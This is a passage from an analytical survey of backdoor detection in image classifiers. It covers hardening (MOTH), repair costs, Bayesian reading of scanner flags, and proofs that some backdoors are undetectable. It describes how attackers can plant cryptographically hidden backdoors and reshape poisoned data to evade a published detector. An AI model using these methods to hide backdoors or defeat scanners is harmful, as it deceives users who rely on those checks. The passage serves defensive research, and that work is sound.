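Some repairs work on natural triggers. MOTH, a method from Tao and colleagues, is a form of hardening, which means retraining a model on triggers generated during the retraining. For a pair of classes a and b, it finds the smallest trigger that makes the model classify images of a as b, and the smallest that does the reverse. It stamps these triggers on images and trains the model to give the correct labels anyway, then repeats the process with new triggers generated for the updated model. As small patterns stop working, the model has to rely on larger and more meaningful features.

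MOTH trains on both directions together because training on one alone can push the boundary too far toward the other class. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the two-way version increased class distances by 29.72% more than a version without two-way training. Since the number of class pairs grows with the square of the number of classes, MOTH also concentrates on the pairs whose distance is growing most. For example, the distance between turtles and birds can grow further than the distance between cats and dogs, which soon reaches a limit.

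MOTH increased the class distances of ordinary models by an average of 119.87%, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. It also lowered the ASR of injected triggers from almost 100% to about 1%, using 5% of the original training data.

Tao and colleagues tested whether hardening removes other kinds of natural trigger. They replaced MOTH's search with their own and retrained two versions of one CIFAR-10 model, one on patches and the other on style changes.

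| | Original model | Hardened against patches | Hardened against style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch in a fixed position, ASR | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch whose position varies, ASR | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| A few pixels set for each image, ASR | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Half of the image replaced, ASR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Color filter, ASR | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
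| Change of style, ASR | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Hardening against patches removed most of the natural patch's effect and lowered accuracy by about two points, but it helped much less against style changes. Neither version of the hardening weakened the composite trigger, which replaces half the image. Tao and colleagues suggest that composite triggers don't depend on the low-level details that hardening removes. A model that learned to ignore half of every image would also classify poorly.

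In their 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues wrote that hardening can remove the vulnerabilities they studied. In the 2024 version, they wrote only that it might do so "to some extent". The caution is justified because the table covers a single model and the patch still worked on more than a quarter of the images.

Hardening lowers accuracy less than strong adversarial training does. Of the preprint's five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, only the most strongly trained one required patches larger than the size limit, and its accuracy was 56.13%, against 75.80% for an ordinary network. Milder training was also unreliable against style changes, whose ASR fell to 20% at one setting but was 60% at a stronger one.

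Larger class distances should also reduce false alarms. Tao and colleagues report that MOTH cut one leading scanner's false alarms by 81.25%, and that DECK, which hardens models against whole-image changes, eliminated the false alarms of a top TrojAI scanner. But a user can't harden a suspect model and then scan it for a backdoor, because hardening removes injected triggers too. Tao and colleagues propose that vendors harden their models before release and publish the class distances. If someone later added a backdoor, the distance between the attacked pair of classes would be unusually short. Very similar classes would still be a problem. For the two TrojAI signs that differ by a single arrow, the trigger remained about as small as an injected one after hardening.

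### Does resistance to repair reveal a trigger's origin?

The idea that a trigger is natural if it is hard to remove holds only if the same repair removes injected triggers without much loss of accuracy and leaves natural triggers largely intact.

The first premise holds for small patches added by ordinary data poisoning, but not for every attack. When Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with NONE on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, the ASR was 1.07% for a 3 × 3 patch, 32.27% for a 15 × 15 patch and 99.82% for a 20 × 20 patch, which covers 39% of the picture. They also simulated an attacker who controls the original training and keeps the internal features of stamped images close to those of clean ones. After repair with NONE, the ASR was still 68–95%. A user who relied on resistance alone would have called these injected triggers natural.

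The second premise is well supported for fine-pruning and for most of the defenses in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but it fails for hardening, which substantially weakened natural patches. A trigger that disappears after hardening could therefore be either natural or planted by an attacker.

How hard a trigger is to remove may reveal more about its cause than about whether an attacker planted it. A pattern that works because a decision boundary is badly angled should be easier to remove, since retraining can move the boundary while keeping the correct labels. A pattern that works because ships and airplanes look similar will be difficult to remove from any accurate model, including a backdoored one. A user who repairs a backdoored model and then finds such a pattern may mistake it for the original trigger.

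The most informative result would be a small trigger that disappears after gentle repair on trusted images with almost no loss of accuracy, which would suggest that the model didn't need its response to the trigger for its ordinary task. The method described earlier that compares a suspect model with a repaired copy uses this idea and assumes that natural triggers survive the repair. The fine-pruning and NAD results make that assumption more plausible, although the method repairs its copy differently. A user would still need to know how much natural triggers usually change under the chosen repair, and the ten models in the unlearning experiment are too few to set a threshold.

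### What repair costs the owner of a clean model

Repairing a clean model after a false alarm usually lowers its accuracy slightly. The loss was 2.8 points in the unlearning experiment, about two points in the test of hardening against patches, and 2.7 points in Arazzi and Nocera's test of automatic repair on falsely flagged models. NONE lowered the accuracy of clean models by 2.33 points on average, but by more than four points on each of three networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. Hardening does make the model more difficult to attack, but fine-pruning leaves natural patches as effective as before.

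Training a new model on the same data may not help either. Tao and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 models, each on a random 80% of the training images, and searched each model for a patch, using the same source and target classes for all three. All the patches were mostly blue, and each worked on 81–96% of the images when tested on the other two models.

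## What a detected small trigger is evidence of

When a scanner finds a small trigger, whether anyone tampered with the model is a separate question from whether anyone could use the trigger to fool it. Nobody had tampered with the three CIFAR-10 models just described, yet a blue patch fooled each of them on most images.

### The weight of one positive scan

What a positive scan says about tampering depends on how often the scanner flags each kind of model. In the second-round TrojAI test with polygon triggers, ABS flagged 92.0% of the backdoored models and 39.5% of the clean ones. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here about 2.3. By Bayes' rule,

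odds of a backdoor after a positive scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 1 model in 100 is backdoored, so the odds before the scan are 1 to 99. A flag from ABS raises them to 2.3 to 99, a probability of about 2.3%. EX-RAY is a filter that dismisses triggers made of the features that naturally separate two classes. With it, the scan flags 71.7% of backdoored models and 3.4% of clean ones, a ratio of about 21, and a flag raises the probability to about 17%.

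In a collection of 10,000 such models, 100 would be backdoored and 9,900 clean. ABS would flag 92 of the backdoored models and about 3,910 of the clean ones. With EX-RAY, it would flag 72 backdoored models and 341 clean ones, so about five of every six flagged models would still be clean.

The 1% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Probability after a flag from ABS | Probability after a flag from ABS with EX-RAY | Probability after ABS with EX-RAY passes the model |
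|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 70% | 3% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% | 95% | 23% |

The last row matches the TrojAI test sets, in which half of the models had backdoors. Even if a scanner's error rates stay the same, 95% of the models it flags in those test sets can have backdoors while most of the models it flags in a public repository are clean.

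Scanning the model again adds little evidence. If a natural trigger caused the first flag, a second scan may find it too, even with a different scanner. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the clean model with the two blue octagons. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice.

### Why the ratio may not carry over

The ratio of 21 comes from one test, on synthetic traffic signs with one kind of trigger. By the counts given earlier, it drops to about 9 for polygons in the third round and 7 in the fourth. At a ratio of 7, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only 6.6%. Liu and colleagues also had access to the models' labels when they chose the size limit, and they ran only the search that suited the trigger, whereas most users would need both searches.

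EX-RAY left no false alarms on ordinary ImageNet models, but it was tested on only 17 clean ones. At 95% confidence, the true false positive rate could be as high as 16%, which would put the ratio at about 6 even if the scanner caught every backdoor. The ratio can't be calculated for many other defenses. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all published defenses were tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate reported.

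A scanner that correctly flags a model as backdoored may still point to the wrong class. In the TrojAI counts, a flag on a backdoored model is a success whichever trigger caused it, and ABS produced 8.5 triggers per model on average. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 model described earlier, a natural frog-to-bird trigger was almost as small as the attacker's. A user who found the natural trigger, trained the model to ignore it and stopped there would have left the attacker's trigger in place.

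### Can planted features look natural?

Better scanners might raise the likelihood ratio, but there may be a limit to how far. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a planted feature and a natural one can be the same thing. Their argument has four premises:

1. Statistical methods can find planted data points when they know the shape of the honest data, for example that it roughly follows a bell curve.
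2. Nobody has such a description of photographs.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks at home in the data. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model's predictions toward "cat".
4. Untampered data contain features that work the same way. In a model trained on ordinary ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can change the prediction to "tennis ball". The CIFAR-10 antlers are another example.

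They conclude that detection is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack.

This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and some examples are weaker than others. A picture with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball, so "tennis ball" is hardly a mistake. The example of the hats is more convincing. Suppose a cat owner who likes dressing up pets had contributed exactly the photographs that the attacker made. The two training sets would be identical and would produce the same range of models, so no test of the model or the data could reveal whether the photographs came from the owner or the attacker.

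Khaddaj and colleagues write about defenders who have the training set. Their argument also applies to scanners, which have only the finished model and therefore less information. But it doesn't show that most attacks are like the hats. Gu and colleagues had to mislabel pictures of stop signs stamped with a yellow square to make a model classify such signs as speed-limit signs, and clean datasets seldom contain many copies of the same strange mistake.

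Some assumption is unavoidable, so Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a feature when exactly k training images contain it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. For instance, a model learns much more about a rare dog breed from one more photograph of it than about sky from one more patch of sky. A successful attack has to raise g from a low value to a high one with only a few images, so its trigger must be strong for some k in that range.

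They tested the idea on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models on random subsets of each. Estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97 in seven versions, and in the eighth after they used smaller subsets. In the first version, removing the highest-scoring tenth of the images and retraining raised accuracy on stamped images from 20% to 85%.

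However, the method cannot report that a training set is clean. It removes a fixed share of the images from any training set, and in an untampered one it would remove those with the strongest natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this kind of outcome because, they argue, a natural feature stronger than the attacker's would make a better trigger, and a defense has no reason to prefer the weaker one. That is a good answer for someone worried about exploitation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an attack took place.

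### Limits on a universal detector

Pichler and colleagues prove a limit mathematically. In their setup, a coin toss decides where a training set of N examples comes from. Either all of them come from a clean distribution P₀, or each has a probability γ of coming from the attacker's distribution P_b. A detector has to work out how the coin landed, and guessing is wrong half of the time. They consider four detectors, each with more information than the last:

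- one with the finished model and some clean examples, like an ordinary scanner;
- one with the training set and some clean examples;
- one with the training set and complete knowledge of P₀;
- one with the training set and complete knowledge of both P₀ and P_b.

A detector can always ignore extra information, so whatever is impossible for the one that knows P₀ is also impossible for a scanner.

The theorem concerns that detector. It applies even when the attacker's data differ greatly from the clean data, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where a distance of 1 means no overlap. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number is finite, say |X|, a detector can keep its error rate at or below α in every case only if

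N ≥ ½ log 2α + √[¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α)].

With α at 10% and β at 0.001, images the size of those in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples.

An artificial example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose clean images were uniformly random grids of pixels, and the attacker drew only from a secret set containing a thousandth of all possible grids. Each of the attacker's images would look like any other random grid, so only repeated images could reveal the attack. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely when N approaches the square root of the number of grids in the attacker's set.

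Photographs are very unlike random grids, and this is the main limit on what the theorem means in practice. The theorem is about a single detector that must work for every clean distribution. It also covers attacks that leave no working trigger, because the definition requires only that the attacker's data be different. The result rules out a universal detector but not a good detector for squares pasted on photographs, as Pichler and colleagues say. They also prove that a detector that knows P₀ can succeed when |X| is small enough. By their formula, with ten possible examples and a tenth of the data poisoned, about 27,000 training examples would be enough for an error rate of 10%.

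The theorem gives a separate attack for each detector rather than one that defeats them all. Pichler and colleagues argue that this should still worry defenders, since an attacker can study a published scanner before choosing an attack. Their example is a detector that checks two-dimensional data along a single direction. An attacker who knows the direction can flip labels and shift points so that nothing changes along it. Poisoning half of the 150 points moved the classifier's boundary, but the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, well above the level that would raise an alarm.

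### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

Cryptography gives a different kind of limit when the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. Every efficient scanner flags models with such a backdoor at practically the same rate as clean models, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds that a model is backdoored.

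They prove two versions, the first for a black-box setting, where the examiner can run the model on any input but can't look inside it. The attacker adds a routine to the classifier that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the routine changes the classifier's answer. Anyone can check a signature, but producing one requires the secret key, so no efficient search will find an input that sets off the backdoor. This works for any classifier, as long as one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. An examiner who reads the network's weights might still notice the routine, because the construction doesn't hide it.

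The second version is white-box, meaning that it holds even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, a 2026 paper on the construction, notes that this guarantee is strictly stronger, since a white-box examiner can also run every black-box test. It applies to a particular network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of

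Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ at random and then learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution tied to a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

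Modern image classifiers have many layers, and training changes all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof depends on a single layer of weights from a known random distribution, and that the designers never tried the construction on a real architecture. Later work has extended the idea to arbitrary neural networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a still-impractical way of scrambling programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) examines the white-box question in pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a version in which even unlimited computing power would not help the examiner.

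White-box undetectable backdoors are a reason to distrust a scan that finds no trigger more than one that finds a trigger. If a scanner finds a small trigger in a model with such a backdoor, it would have been just as likely to find one in a version without the backdoor.

### What practical scanners assume

None of these results rules out catching the attacks that people commonly test. Each scanner succeeds by assuming something about clean models or attackers, and most of the assumptions have known exceptions:

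| Method | What it assumes | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Untouched classes need much larger patterns than the attacked one | Two signs that differ only in a small symbol |
| EX-RAY | An injected trigger doesn't use the features that separate the two classes | A red polygon, where a red border separates the classes |
| CSO | An injected trigger doesn't use the target class's own features | An attack that strengthens those features |
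| Calibration on reference models | A clean model scores like the reference models | A clean model trained on photographs with watermarks that the references lacked |
| Comparison with a repaired copy | The repair removes injected triggers and leaves natural ones | An injected trigger that survives the repair |
| Removing the strongest feature | An attack has taken place, and its trigger is the strongest feature | Any clean training set |

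A likelihood ratio measured in a laboratory holds for a new model only if the model's classes, training data and possible attackers resemble those in the test.

### Three views of a natural trigger

Suppose the user somehow learns that the trigger is natural. Researchers disagree about whether the scanner has then made a mistake.

Liu and colleagues count the detection of a natural trigger as a false alarm, because they regard natural triggers as inevitable and the makers of the models as blameless. For example, a classifier can't tell apart two octagonal signs that differ only in their symbols if it ignores the symbols. They want backdoor scanners to aim for the low false warning rate that people expect of antivirus software. They say a user should reject a model with an injected trigger as malicious, but can keep using one with a natural trigger, with some care and a way of tolerating errors.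 They suggest that publishers list how similar a model's classes are, so that users know what to expect. The distinction also matters because an injected trigger means that someone hostile has had access to the model or its data and already knows how to exploit the trigger.

Some natural triggers can be avoided. They were inevitable for the octagons, but not for the clean ImageNet model that labeled turtles as birds, where retraining moved those two classes much farther apart. A maker who could easily have fixed a weakness bears some responsibility for it.

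Tao and colleagues consider the problem from the attacker's perspective. An attacker needs a pattern that works, whatever its origin. An attacker who uses a natural trigger doesn't have to poison any data or have access to the training process. A copy of the clean model and a few sample images are enough, and anyone can get both if the model is public. The pattern may also be less conspicuous than an injected one, as the small VGG16 patch was. On this view, a scanner that flags a natural trigger has found a real vulnerability, like an accidental security hole in software.

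Some defenses also protect poorly against natural triggers. Tao and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, which covers each part of an image in turn with a black mask and checks whether the predictions agree. It could guarantee the right label for only 0.20% of images with natural patches and for none with three other kinds of natural trigger. They explain that the method is designed for triggers small enough for a mask to cover, while many natural triggers spread over a larger area.

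Tao and colleagues also ran a search designed to expose injected triggers on a clean ImageNet model, after smoothing the model's responses. The patterns it found worked on only about 2% of images. They count this as a failure because the search missed the model's natural triggers. However, a search that finds injected triggers and misses natural ones would be ideal for detecting tampering, though one clean model is far too few to establish that this search does so.

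Natural and injected triggers are not equally dangerous. An attacker has much more control over an injected trigger, and it usually works much more reliably, but more people can use a natural one. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone may be able to exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, while their backdoors require a secret key.

In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues take a position between these two. Their patch experiment supports treating natural triggers as a weaker class. Its images include weather and changing backgrounds, so they are closer to what an attacker with a sticker would face than finished images with patches pasted in. But their executive summary warns that natural trojans "can potentially be exploited, just like the deliberately planned triggers". The experiment and the warning are compatible if the warning concerns shortcuts in general, such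 as soccer fields near schools, and not just small patches. The summary also says that some methods built to detect attacks can help find and fix ordinary flaws.

The first two views conflict less than they seem to. All six people who wrote the EX-RAY paper also co-wrote the survey by Tao and colleagues. A natural trigger is a false alarm in the EX-RAY paper, which is about whether somebody attacked the model, but a discovery in the survey, which is about whether somebody could attack it. The TrojAI experiment adds a measurement that matters only to the second question. A company deciding whether to accuse a supplier needs to know whether somebody attacked the model, while one deciding whether to put the classifier in a car needs to know how well the trigger works on a real road.

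### Evidence that would change the verdict

A trigger that fails on images that weren't used to find it is of little use to an attacker and gives almost no evidence about whether the model was tampered with. A trigger that works on nearly all of them is a real weakness that an attacker can exploit, at least if they can alter the image file. To find out whether the trigger would also work as a sticker, the user has to print it and photograph it from different angles.

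A very high success rate also makes tampering somewhat more likely. Only three of the survey's 20 CIFAR-10 models had a universal patch with a success rate above 95%. If every injected trigger exceeded that level, finding a trigger above it would multiply the odds of a backdoor by nearly 7. This figure is rough because the survey tried only a few targets per model, and it applies only to patches within the survey's size limit. A high success rate is much weaker evidence in Neural Cleanse's results, because its search requires one.

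A pattern that resembles the target class, such as one with antlers or a beak, is more likely to be natural. EX-RAY checks for resemblance by comparing internal features. Among the second-round models that ABS had flagged for polygons, EX-RAY kept the flag on 78% of the backdoored models and 9% of the clean ones. A kept flag therefore multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 9, and a dropped flag divides them by about 4. Judging resemblance by eye is riskier, because a natural pattern may have no recognizable features, like the one that turned turtles into birds, and an attacker can use hats or pieces of a dog's face as triggers. Resemblance does not directly show whether the pattern can be exploited.

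The user can test a detected trigger by stamping it on images and running them through models that other people trained for the same task. If it works there too, the cause is probably something the models share, such as similar classes or a shortcut in the data, because an attacker's trigger normally has no effect on a model that never learned it. An attacker's trigger can transfer, however, if the models were trained on the same poisoned public dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which about 100 altered examples were enough to attack models trained on data from the web. The best comparison is therefore with a model trained on separately collected images.

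Failure to transfer is weaker evidence, because many natural triggers depend on the network's design. Tao and colleagues found that patterns made on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, but the catlike patch made on the transformer fooled the ResNet-50 on 72.40% of dog images. A pattern that transfers should make the user less suspicious of the supplier but more worried about attacks, since an attacker could develop it without access to the user's model.

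**Provenance.** A record of who trained the model, and of the data and code they used, changes the probability of a backdoor before the scan. If it lowers that probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the probability after a flag from ABS with EX-RAY falls from 17% to 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger form, in which the trainer proves mathematically that they followed the agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box attack in the same paper changes only those. The client could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Such proofs currently take much more computation than the training itself, and they are much harder to use when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the model.

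Good provenance does nothing to make a natural trigger safer. The VGG16 with the small, highly effective patch came from PyTorch's official website.
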